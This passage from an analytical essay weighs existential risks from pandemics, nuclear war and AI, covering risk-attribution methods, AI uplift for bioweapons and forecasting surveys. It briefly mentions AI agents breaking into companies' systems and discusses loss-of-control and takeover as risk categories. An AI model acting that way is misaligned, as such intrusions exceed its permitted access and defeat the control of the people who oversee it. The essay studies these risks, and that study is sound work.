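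Small groups might have the motive that states lack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in order to cause human extinction. It failed with anthrax and killed people with a nerve agent instead. Groups like this are very rare, and so far they have lacked the ability to cause a pandemic. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, and they killed five people. The worry is that the skill and money required will keep falling. (AI might speed this up, though Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* finds the evidence limited and the experts divided.)

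A laboratory accident could start a pandemic without anyone intending harm. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the outbreak ended there, but some laboratories work with viruses that do. Estimates of the risk differ enormously. *Gain-of-Function Research* describes how Lipsitch and Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory per year of starting a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own work, and arrived at one pandemic every 33 billion years. No set of safety procedures justifies confidence in an interval more than twice the age of the universe.

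### Whether 1 in 30 is too high

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made several rough estimates of the extinction risk. The table converts the yearly ones to a century.

| Method | Extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 2008 conference survey | 2% by 2100 |
| Research on dangerous pathogens, including misuse | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 per century |
| Trend in deaths from terrorism | 1 in 7,000 per century |
| Trend in deaths from war | 1 in 20,000 per century |

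Only the survey's estimate is near Ord's 1 in 30, and the survey is the least objective of the four sources. The other three estimates are far lower, but they are weaker evidence against him than they appear because each depends on a guess. The estimate for research assumes that one in 10,000 pandemics from such work would end humanity's prospects, a number that Millett and Snyder-Beattie call somewhat arbitrary. If it were one in 100, the estimated risk would be a hundred times higher. The estimates from terrorism and war extend a curve far beyond any recorded event, a method that is also unreliable for natural epidemics. They also assume that the future will resemble the past, although the argument for a higher risk is that biotechnology is changing what attackers can do.

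Fodor's review of *The Precipice* takes a different approach and asks what would have to go wrong. He names five conditions for extinction:

- a pathogen capable of causing it is biologically possible
- technology advances far enough for somebody to make it
- somebody with both the desire and the ability produces and releases it
- quarantine and other public health measures fail everywhere
- medicine fails to produce a treatment or vaccine in time

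He thinks each of these is unlikely. If about 7,000 people are enough to sustain the species, the pathogen would have to leave fewer than one person in a million alive, and even a disease that killed 90% of humanity would fall far short of that. Changing one trait of a pathogen also tends to change its other traits. In one influenza experiment that Ord cites, the altered virus could spread through the air between ferrets, but none of the animals it infected that way died. A state would struggle to use such a weapon as a deterrent, because proving that it existed could reveal enough for other countries to prepare. A quarantine that worked in a single country might also save the species.

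Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 requires the five conditions to have an average probability of about 51%. At 25% each, the overall probability is about 1 in 1,000, and at 10% it is 1 in 100,000. Nobody can reliably tell 51% from 25% for events like these, so a thirtyfold disagreement about the overall probability may come from modest disagreements about the individual conditions.

The last two conditions are also less independent than they look. They matter only if somebody has already built a pathogen capable of causing extinction, and that person would presumably have tried to make quarantine and medicine fail. Fodor expects defensive research to stay ahead, since far more people work on curing disease than on causing it. But a defender has to develop, make and distribute a cure after the outbreak starts, while an attacker can prepare for years.

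Ord's estimate also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers, as some people point out in reply to Fodor, but this probably explains little of the gap because Ord is fairly optimistic about recovery. It matters more for someone less optimistic. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a scenario in which a pandemic disrupts food, water, power and policing, killing many people who never caught the disease. Fodor doubts that famine would kill all the survivors, since a smaller population would have more stored food per person.

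His first condition looks less unlikely than it did in 2020. In 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They fear that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. No one had made such bacteria at the time, and their effects are still a hypothesis, but the warning makes it harder to assume that an extinction-level agent is biologically impossible.

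Ord's figure still seems too high on this evidence, mainly because few people would want to kill everyone and those few have been bad at it. But we can't tell from it whether the true risk is 1 in 300 or 1 in 30,000. A researcher at the think tank RAND, whose team studied whether AI could wipe out humanity using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, wrote in Scientific American that doing so would be very hard but not out of the question.

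### Defences

A pandemic grows only while each infected person infects more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. In the simplest model, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

With R at 3, about 94% of people catch the disease. Halving R to 1.5 lowers that to 58%, and pushing R below 1 prevents a pandemic. A measure that saves lives in a pandemic can therefore prevent one if it works well enough. Cirillo and Taleb warn against basing policy on the average results of such models, because most of the danger lies in the extreme cases.

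**Surveillance** lets the response begin while an outbreak is smaller. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak nine days earlier means an eighth as many cases when the response begins. Sequencing genetic material in sewage can reveal a new pathogen before doctors recognise it, but other countries benefit only if someone tells them. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement but left the rules for sharing pathogen samples to a later annex. The United States, which had taken no part in the final agreement, left the organization in January 2026.

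**Vaccines** mostly reduce deaths after a pandemic has begun. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and several governments have since backed a target of 100 days. In August 2025, however, the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although mRNA technology had produced some of the fastest Covid-19 vaccines.

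**Protective equipment** works before anyone has identified the pathogen. Good respirators lower R and let the people who run hospitals, farms and power stations keep working, which makes a wider collapse less likely. They need to be stockpiled before the outbreak, since everyone will want them at once.

**Screening DNA orders** is meant to prevent attacks. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening does nothing to prevent natural outbreaks and little to stop a state with its own laboratories. The American rules covered only buyers with federal research funding, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace them within 90 days.

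Strong vaccines and protective equipment may also make an attack less likely, because a weapon that would probably fail is less attractive. They can do much more to prevent extinction than to reduce the death toll. Reliably protecting a million people would save only about one person in 8,000, but it would leave more than a hundred times Fodor's minimum population. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that only a relatively small share of health security funding goes to projects that reduce the risk of biological catastrophe.

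### How the evidence compares with that for AI

Researchers have much more evidence on pandemics than on agentic AI. The pandemic evidence includes death tolls from many centuries, histories of state weapons programmes and records of laboratory accidents. The record for AI agents covers a few years, and its best-documented case is a break-in that OpenAI could still stop.

That advantage largely disappears when estimating the risk of extinction. About two-thirds of humanity survived the Black Death, and extinction would require almost no survivors. Nobody has observed a worldwide death toll between those two, or an AI system that people permanently failed to control. Estimates for both threats therefore rely on arguments about what future technology will make possible and what people will do to stop it.

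Unlike a pathogen, an AI system with the goal of killing everyone could look for survivors. A pathogen can evolve, but it can't make plans, and it reaches a remote island only if a person, an animal or the wind carries it there.

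## Counting AI's effect on the other risks

If a terrorist designs a pathogen with a chatbot's help and the resulting pandemic ends civilisation, the catastrophe could be listed under pandemics or AI. Listing it under both would count it twice, but listing it only under pandemics would understate the risk from AI, because without the chatbot there might have been no pathogen. Ord's table and most p(doom) figures don't specify how to classify such cases.

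### Risk factors

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues how he measures a risk factor, such as climate change when it makes war more likely. He imagines removing the factor for the next century and asks how far total existential risk would fall. For war between great powers, he thinks it would fall by about a tenth. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 percentage points, roughly seventeen times his estimate for nuclear war. The figure is larger because countries at peace would cooperate better against every threat and build fewer weapons.

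Ord's rough guess for climate change as a risk factor is between 0.1% and 1%. That is higher than the 1 in 9,000 calculated earlier, which covered only the nuclear wars that warming might cause. Ord's guess also reflects that governments and campaigners who are busy with climate change have less money, attention and goodwill left for other threats.

The measure puts risks and risk factors on the same scale. Someone working on US-China relations may be reducing existential risk far more than someone tracking asteroids. But Ord calls this "a dangerous observation". Almost everything, including education, affects total risk a little, so people could use the idea to justify work they already wanted to do.

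Contributions measured this way overlap. Removing either climate change or great-power war might prevent a great-power war over water shortages, so that war counts towards both. AI complicates the count further because it is both a direct risk, through takeover, and a possible risk factor for pandemics and war.

### Three ways to divide one total

To illustrate the overlap with invented numbers, suppose AI takeover has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A pandemic would have a 1% chance without AI, but AI raises this to 3%. Risks this small can be added, so the total is about 8%.

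| Rule | AI | Pandemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 5 points | 3 points | 8 |
| Fall in the total if removed | 7 points | 3 points | 10 |
| Shapley value | 6 points | 2 points | 8 |

Under the direct-cause rule, every pandemic counts as a pandemic, whoever or whatever helped to start it.

Ord's button gives a different split. Without AI, the total risk would fall from 8% to 1%, so AI accounts for 7 points. Without pandemics, it would fall to 5%, so pandemics account for 3. These add up to 10 points rather than 8 because two points of the risk require both AI and a pathogen, and are therefore counted twice.

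The Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing what several parties produce together, splits those two points evenly. The calculation starts from a world with neither cause, adds the causes one at a time, and averages each cause's contribution over both possible orders. If AI comes first, it adds 5 points and pandemics then add 3. If pandemics come first, they add 1 point and AI then adds 7.

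AI's share = (5 + 7) / 2 = 6

Pandemics' share = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defends the rule with an example about two donors. Alice and Bob can jointly fund a project that needs both gifts and produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. If each donor counts only what would be lost without their own gift, the joint project looks better, at 15 units against 10, even though the separate projects produce 20 in total. The Shapley value credits each donor with 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so it favours the separate projects. Donors who compared the totals would also choose correctly, so the example is a better argument against adding up individual impacts than for using Shapley values to make decisions.

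Which rule to use depends on what the number is for. A health ministry deciding how many respirators to stockpile needs the 3-point figure from the direct-cause rule, since people will need respirators however the pandemic started. The same rule suits forecasting surveys, because it is usually easier to establish what killed people than what would have happened without AI.

A government deciding whether to ban AI needs the 7-point figure, because a completely successful ban would change the total by that much. The contributions add up to more than 8, but that only causes an error if someone uses their sum as the total.

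The Shapley value is useful for dividing a bill, where the shares have to add up to the whole, as they would if AI companies and companies that make DNA had to pay into a disaster fund in proportion to the danger they create. But it requires an estimate of the total risk for every combination of causes, which means four estimates for two causes and 1,024 for ten. The shares also depend on which causes are on the list. If the two shared points need AI, a pathogen and a terrorist, adding terrorists as a separate cause reduces AI's part of them from 1 point to 0.67, although AI is just as dangerous as before.

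In this example, only the 5 points for takeover measure the risk from agentic AI. The two extra points of pandemic risk come from misuse, which perfectly obedient AI wouldn't prevent. Quoting 7% as the danger from AI agents therefore includes a problem that needs a different solution.

### How much of AI's risk is loss of control

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, tries to estimate these parts separately. All of its estimates are conditional on somebody developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2070.

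| Kind of catastrophe | Loss of control | Other AI routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, so existential | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| All | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The essay bases its 26% total on forecasts from the site Metaculus. Forecasters there gave a 38% chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that, if this happened, an AI failure would be the cause. Multiplying these gives 17%, and dividing by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26%. The essay then sorts possible futures by how fiercely developers compete, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the systems share human aims. For each combination, it gives a guess at how often a catastrophe would involve loss of control and how often humanity could recover.

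By their figures, the other routes cause nearly twice as many catastrophes as loss of control. But about 63% of the loss-of-control catastrophes are permanent, compared with about 35% of the others, so the two pose almost equal existential risk.

The difference between 5.7% and 6.0% means nothing, since both figures come from single guesses with no range around them. Dividing by 65% is correct only if every AI catastrophe happens in a world that had AGI by 2070; if some don't, the 26% is too high. The split between the columns also depends on the choice to count mixed cases as loss of control, such as when a power-seeking system damages public debate until a nuclear war breaks out. The Metaculus question was about AI failures, so some forecasters may have put AI-assisted pandemics under biology, in which case the starting total would leave out some of the catastrophes that the 6.0% is supposed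 to cover. The essay gives a reason to doubt that takeover makes up nearly all of AI's existential risk, but it can't establish that the split is even.

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a website that leaves the numbers to its users. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains how it works. Users choose a catastrophe E and a period, then enter their own probabilities on a tree of pathways. The top of the tree is the equation

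P(E) = P(A) × P(E, given A) + P(not A) × P(E, given not A)

where A means that AI makes E more likely. The branch for AI-driven danger then divides according to whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several. For a single system, users also say whether it has a model of the catastrophe it might cause, and whether it expects that catastrophe to happen.

This gives a fourth answer to the invented example. Someone certain of the example's numbers would put all 8 points in the AI-driven branch, including the 1 point of pandemic risk that would exist without AI. The branch measures the total risk in a world that AI makes more dangerous, so reading it as the risk AI adds overstates AI's contribution.

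The map is more useful for finding why two people disagree. In one of Herrington's examples, one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if the danger comes from several AI systems, and another gives 15%. If the first person adopted the 15%, their overall estimate would move 2.2 percentage points closer to the second person's. Building the tree also led the team to take more seriously the possibility that a capable system with good aims makes a terrible mistake, which is neither misuse nor a takeover.

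Readers objected that the map leaves out the questions that matter most to them, including how fast AI will improve, whether current safety methods will keep working, and whether governments will agree to a ban. Herrington replied that any structure meant for everyone will contain parts that some people find meaningless. That seems right, but it limits how many disagreements people can locate with the map.

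### AI and biological weapons

The best direct evidence that AI raises another risk would be an experiment in which people with AI get further towards making a dangerous virus than people without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial close to this, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

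Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. But the group with AI did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis the researchers added afterwards suggests AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got genetic sequences wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

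Forecasters expect a much larger effect if AI becomes good enough. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reach several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. But Hong and colleagues report that leading models already outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, and the novices in their trial still gained little. A high test score may therefore be a poor sign that an attacker could succeed, at least one without training.

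*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a condition closer to what the trial measured. It estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and if a study of how an attack would work in practice also showed a significant effect. It equates this rise with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic.

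Hong and colleagues found a fall of 1.4 percentage points instead of a rise of ten. But there were only nine successes in total, so the margin of error includes a rise of about ten points. The result is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into virologists, but it does not rule out a serious effect. Developers have also released better models since then, and the result has little bearing on how much AI could help a trained scientist.

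None of these figures is an estimate of existential risk. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000. There's no good reason to expect the experts' fivefold increase to apply to Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, which would raise it to 1 in 6. Helping more people copy a known virus makes ordinary epidemics more likely, but extinction would probably require someone to design a far worse virus. Ord may also have already allowed for AI in his figure.

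### Nuclear decisions and rivalry between states

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no one gives it control of the weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this could happen if the United States and China compete to build superintelligence first.

Faster, more automated warfare would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Several countries have given assurances that people will stay in charge of nuclear launches, but a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might be tempted to automate the decision. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Such a system might be calmer than a frightened official, but it might also miss something that any person would notice, or an enemy might trick it. A faster system could also leave no time for the kind of judgment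 Petrov had to make in 1983, when he had to decide whether an alarm was false.

Governments can't measure AI as easily as they can count missiles, so two rivals might both believe they would win a war, especially if one had secretly broken into the other's computer systems. States might also fear that a rival's AI will find their submarines or build a perfect missile defence, leaving them unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts even with superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a state can still be quick to shoot if it wrongly believes a first strike is coming.

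These are arguments about what could happen, and nobody has measured how much AI changes the probability of war. If great-power war accounts for 1.7 percentage points of existential risk, as Ord estimates, and rivalry over AI makes such a war a tenth more likely, AI adds about 0.17 points, which is more than the total he assigns to nuclear war. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a new great-power war at about one in three over roughly 30 years, so an increase of a tenth would bring it to about 37%. According to the same article, the next one will probably cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a reason not to treat every such war as a near-extinction.

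Rivalry between countries also affects the risk of an AI takeover. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries racing each other would cut corners on safety and might lose control of what they build. Removing either the AI or the rivalry would prevent a takeover that resulted from such a race, so the overlap in the pandemic example appears here too.

### AI as protection

AI's gross contribution to existential risk is all the risk it creates. Its net contribution is that amount minus the risk it prevents, so it would be negative if AI prevented more risk than it created. AI could plausibly prevent risk in several ways. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, reduce wars started by misjudgement, and ease conflicts over scarce resources through economic growth. It might also help scientists detect outbreaks earlier and design vaccines faster.

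There is little evidence that AI is already doing this on a scale that matters. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 1,291 studies and finds that 82% of those on the environment present AI's effects as positive. Most of these studies examine specific applications, many of them designed to help the environment, such as smarter electricity grids. Among the few that consider wider effects on behaviour and institutions, such as people consuming more when things get cheaper, only 53% are positive. The share of favourable studies also doesn't measure how much good AI does. Even if AI solved every environmental problem, it would remove only 0.2 percentage points of direct existential risk on Ord's figures.

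Pandemics offer more room for improvement, at 3.3 points. But designing a vaccine faster is only part of a defence, because somebody still has to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade a government to pay for it.

AI also can't remove more risk than the other threats pose, which is about 9 points in total by Ord's estimates. The table shows how much of that AI would have to remove to offset the risk it creates.

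| Existential risk that AI creates | Share of the other risks it must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 111%, which is impossible |

Someone who accepts Ord's 10% for AI therefore can't consistently argue that AI makes this century safer overall, unless they rate the other risks higher than he does. A sceptic who puts AI's risk at 0.1% can argue this if AI improves pandemic defences even slightly. People who disagree about whether AI makes the century safer therefore mostly disagree about how likely an AI takeover is.

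The argument gets stronger over a longer period, because humanity may face the risk of takeover only once, while the other threats return every century. At 9% per century, those threats would have a 61% chance of ending humanity's prospects within a thousand years, and a one-time 10% risk could be worth taking if it removed most of that danger.

But this compares building advanced AI now with never building it, and people could also build it later. At 9% per century, a ten-year delay exposes humanity to about 0.9 percentage points of risk from the other threats. If developers used those years to cut the risk of takeover from 10% to 8%, the delay would lower the total risk. Supporters of hurrying therefore have to show that AI will protect people, that extra time would do little to make it safer, and that less dangerous tools, such as programs that only design vaccines, couldn't provide most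 of the protection in the meantime.

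## Whether agentic AI ranks first

The estimates for AI, nuclear war and pandemics in the preceding sections mostly come from different people using different definitions and time periods. Ord compared all the threats on one scale, but the estimates are his alone. A fairer ranking needs a group of people to judge every threat over the same period and by the same definition of disaster.

### The tournament of 2022

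The largest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hindustan Times' *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, 65 experts on particular threats such as nuclear war, biological weapons and AI, and 15 experts on extinction in general. They worked in teams through four stages, wrote out their reasons, tried to persuade one another, and could win prizes for good explanations.

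Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward the people who made them, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored well if they came close. The hope is that the easiest way to predict careful people's answers is to work out the right one. But the method can also reward people for knowing their colleagues' opinions. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had often discussed forecasts with each other.

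The tournament used the Institute's usual 10% threshold for a catastrophe and defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Neither definition includes an AI takeover that leaves most people alive, so the results leave out part of AI's existential risk.

The table gives the median answers, most of them from a write-up Rose Hadshar produced with the Institute. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey run after the tournament, because the project's funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The experts' totals are rounded figures from Hindustan Times.

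| Threat | Who answered | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | superforecasters | 0.01% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 12% | 0.02% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | superforecasters | 0.5% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | superforecasters | – | 1% | – | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | superforecasters | – | 0.8% | – | 0.01% |
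| Other natural causes | superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | superforecasters | 0.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | all experts | – | about 20% | – | about 6% |

### How the outcome and the period change the order

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction, evidently because they expected a nuclear war to leave survivors. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates suggests that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear ones. The same calculation with the AI experts' estimates gives one in four for AI.

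The two kinds of pandemic also switch order, with natural pathogens slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe and engineered ones more than five times as likely to cause extinction. Many people could accept both estimates, since they fit the argument that evolution rarely favours a disease that kills nearly everyone.

The ranking also depends on the period. Superforecasters rated nuclear war ten times more likely than AI to cause extinction by 2030, and they also put asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes ahead of AI. For extinction by 2050, their medians were 0.03% for AI and 0.01% for nuclear war. That makes AI's lead threefold for 2050, and it is fivefold for 2100, although Hadshar describes it as roughly tenfold for both. The lead may be smaller still among the superforecasters who were best at reciprocal scoring. The top fifth gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by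 2100, close to the 0.074% that superforecasters as a whole gave nuclear war.

All the AI figures also cover more than agentic AI. The essay in the previous section that divided AI catastrophes by cause attributed about 35% of all catastrophes and 49% of permanent ones to loss of control. If the superforecasters' figures split the same way, agentic AI would have about a 0.75% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, well behind nuclear war and slightly behind each kind of pandemic. Its chance of causing extinction would be about 0.19%, still two and a half times that of nuclear war. These numbers are very rough because the split comes from one essay's guesses and uses different definitions. Still, they show that agentic AI can easily drop from second place to fourth when the ranking is based on mass death and leaves out misuse.

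### Why the medians do not add up

The superforecasters' estimates for catastrophe by 2100 from individual threats add up to about 8%, less than the 9.05% they gave for any cause. Overlap between the threats would make the total smaller than the sum, so it can't explain the gap.

One reason is that the organisers asked about the total separately, and it includes causes missing from the list, such as climate change and dangers nobody has thought of. Another is that the medians for individual threats need not add up to the median total, even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters each worry about a different threat, giving it 9% and the other two threats 1% each. The median for each threat is then 1%, so the three medians add up to 3%, although each forecaster's own total is about 11%.

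The gap is much larger for extinction. The separate medians add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% total. AI's share of the superforecasters' extinction risk is therefore 38% if we divide by their total and 81% if we divide by the sum. For catastrophe the two methods give similar shares, 24% and 27%. AI is the largest named cause of extinction by either method, but it makes up most of the risk only if we divide by the sum.

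A similar calculation for the experts gives AI 60% of the risk of catastrophe and 50% of the risk of extinction. But it compares AI figures from about 30 AI experts with totals from experts of every kind. People who choose to study a danger probably tend to rate it highly, which would inflate AI's share.

### What happened to the short-range forecasts

Participants could update their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how well the participants did.

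They had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems actually achieved on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
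| QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But a better language model tends to do better on all four, so the combined evidence is stronger than any single result but weaker than 65 to 1. It also concerns only how fast AI would improve, and someone who was badly wrong about mathematics tests could still be right that AI won't kill anyone.

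Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because both overestimated green technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and experts expected 0.6 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual participants easily beat educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, which is a reason to use medians despite the problem with adding them.

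The organisers had hoped to find out whose views on extinction deserved more trust, but they found almost no relationship between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about any of the long-range risks. The superforecasters' record therefore doesn't give us much reason to trust their low figure for AI, and the experts' smaller errors about mathematics don't give us much reason to trust the experts instead.

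The misses on AI still matter for the ranking, because the chance of an AI catastrophe depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave forecasts assuming that AI able to cheaply replace human labour existed by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and their median for extinction by 2200 was 3%. The survey had no matching question about catastrophe, but doubling the 2.13% forecast for AI would put it above the 4% for nuclear war. Superforecasters who now expect such AI decades before 2070 might well rank AI first for both extinction and catastrophe.

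### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, participants answered questions about a catastrophe from any source and about one directly caused by AI, using the tournament's 10% threshold. They answered for different rates of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

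| Median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | – | 15% |
| AI's share of the total | about 30% | 67% |

Dividing the median estimate for AI (10%) by the median for any cause (15%) gives 67%. The Forecasting Research Institute got the same share by calculating each expert's own ratio and taking the median. The two methods agree partly by luck. If three experts gave AI 1%, 10% and 14%, and gave any cause 20%, 12% and 15%, the medians would still be 10% and 15%, and their ratio 67%. But the experts' own ratios would be 5%, 83% and 93%, with a median of 83%. The median of individual ratios is the better measure of what a typical expert believes about AI's share.

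If progress is rapid, the typical expert gives AI a share above half, which puts it first however the rest is divided. With a share of 30%, AI could be well behind nuclear war, as it was for the superforecasters in 2022, or it could rank first, somewhat ahead of each of several other threats.

The risk from causes other than AI seems to change little between the scenarios. It is about five percentage points if progress is rapid. If AI's 30% share is also roughly the ratio of the medians in the slow scenario, the total risk there is about 6.7%, which leaves nearly five points for other causes. The experts apparently think that fast AI progress adds a new danger without making the old ones much better or worse.

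In their written reasons, experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated pandemics and nuclear war as large dangers in their own right. The first group may have counted wars or pandemics that AI only made more likely, even though the question was about direct causes. The 67% therefore probably overestimates AI's direct share, and overestimates agentic AI's share by even more.

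Neither scenario describes 2026 very well. Agents that work for days and break into other companies' systems are already more than just capable assistants, but machines that surpass the best surgeons and electricians by 2030 would be an extraordinary change. An expert who expects something between the two might reasonably give AI about half of the total, which would put it first or close to it. The threshold for a disaster also matters a lot. Asked about a smaller one, the median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts most commonly expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure to be the cause.

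### Counting years of healthy life

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 specialists, published a very different comparison in October 2026. It considered hundreds of threats and selected 17, which NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act* lists. They include nuclear conflict, malicious use of AI, natural pandemics and climate change, but also smoking, high blood pressure, income inequality and obesity.

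The Commission compares the threats by disability-adjusted life years, each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. According to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, it measures the difference in expected losses between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for each threat from 2025 to 2100. This difference is the amount of lost health that better policy might prevent, so a threat that nobody could do anything about would score zero, however many people it killed.

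The estimated loss from malicious AI is about 10.4 billion healthy years, roughly the same as from natural pandemics or obesity, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. A risk of extinction can score the same as obesity because the measure multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. If an event killed ten billion people and each lost 40 years of healthy life, the loss would be 400 billion years. A 2.6% chance of such an event gives an expected loss of 10.4 billion years, and so does a 26% chance of an event that kills a tenth as many people. The measure treats these as equally bad, although humanity could recover from the second.

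It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Extinction would prevent all future generations, while obesity shortens lives within each generation. Someone who cares only about people alive this century could accept the Commission's near-tie between AI and obesity, but caring about humanity's long-term future as well would mean ranking AI far ahead.

The Commission deals with this by giving extinction its own level. Its findings form a pyramid, with threats that could cause human extinction by 2100 at the top and threats that could each cause the loss of more than a billion healthy years below them. Only nuclear conflict and malicious AI are at the top, and an editorial in the journal calls the likelihood of both low. Natural pandemics and climate change are on the second level. Press reports blur the two levels. TecnoAndroid's *The Lancet*, for example, opens by saying that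 all 17 threats could bring extinction, then describes a pyramid in which only two can.

"Malicious use" is a confusing name for the AI entry. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a passage in which the Commission includes loss of control through "agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", alongside bioweapons and attacks on hospitals and banks. The 10.4 billion years therefore combine misuse with takeover, and the total doesn't show how much comes from agentic AI. AI also appears in the nuclear entry, which includes AI launching the weapons as a possible cause of war.

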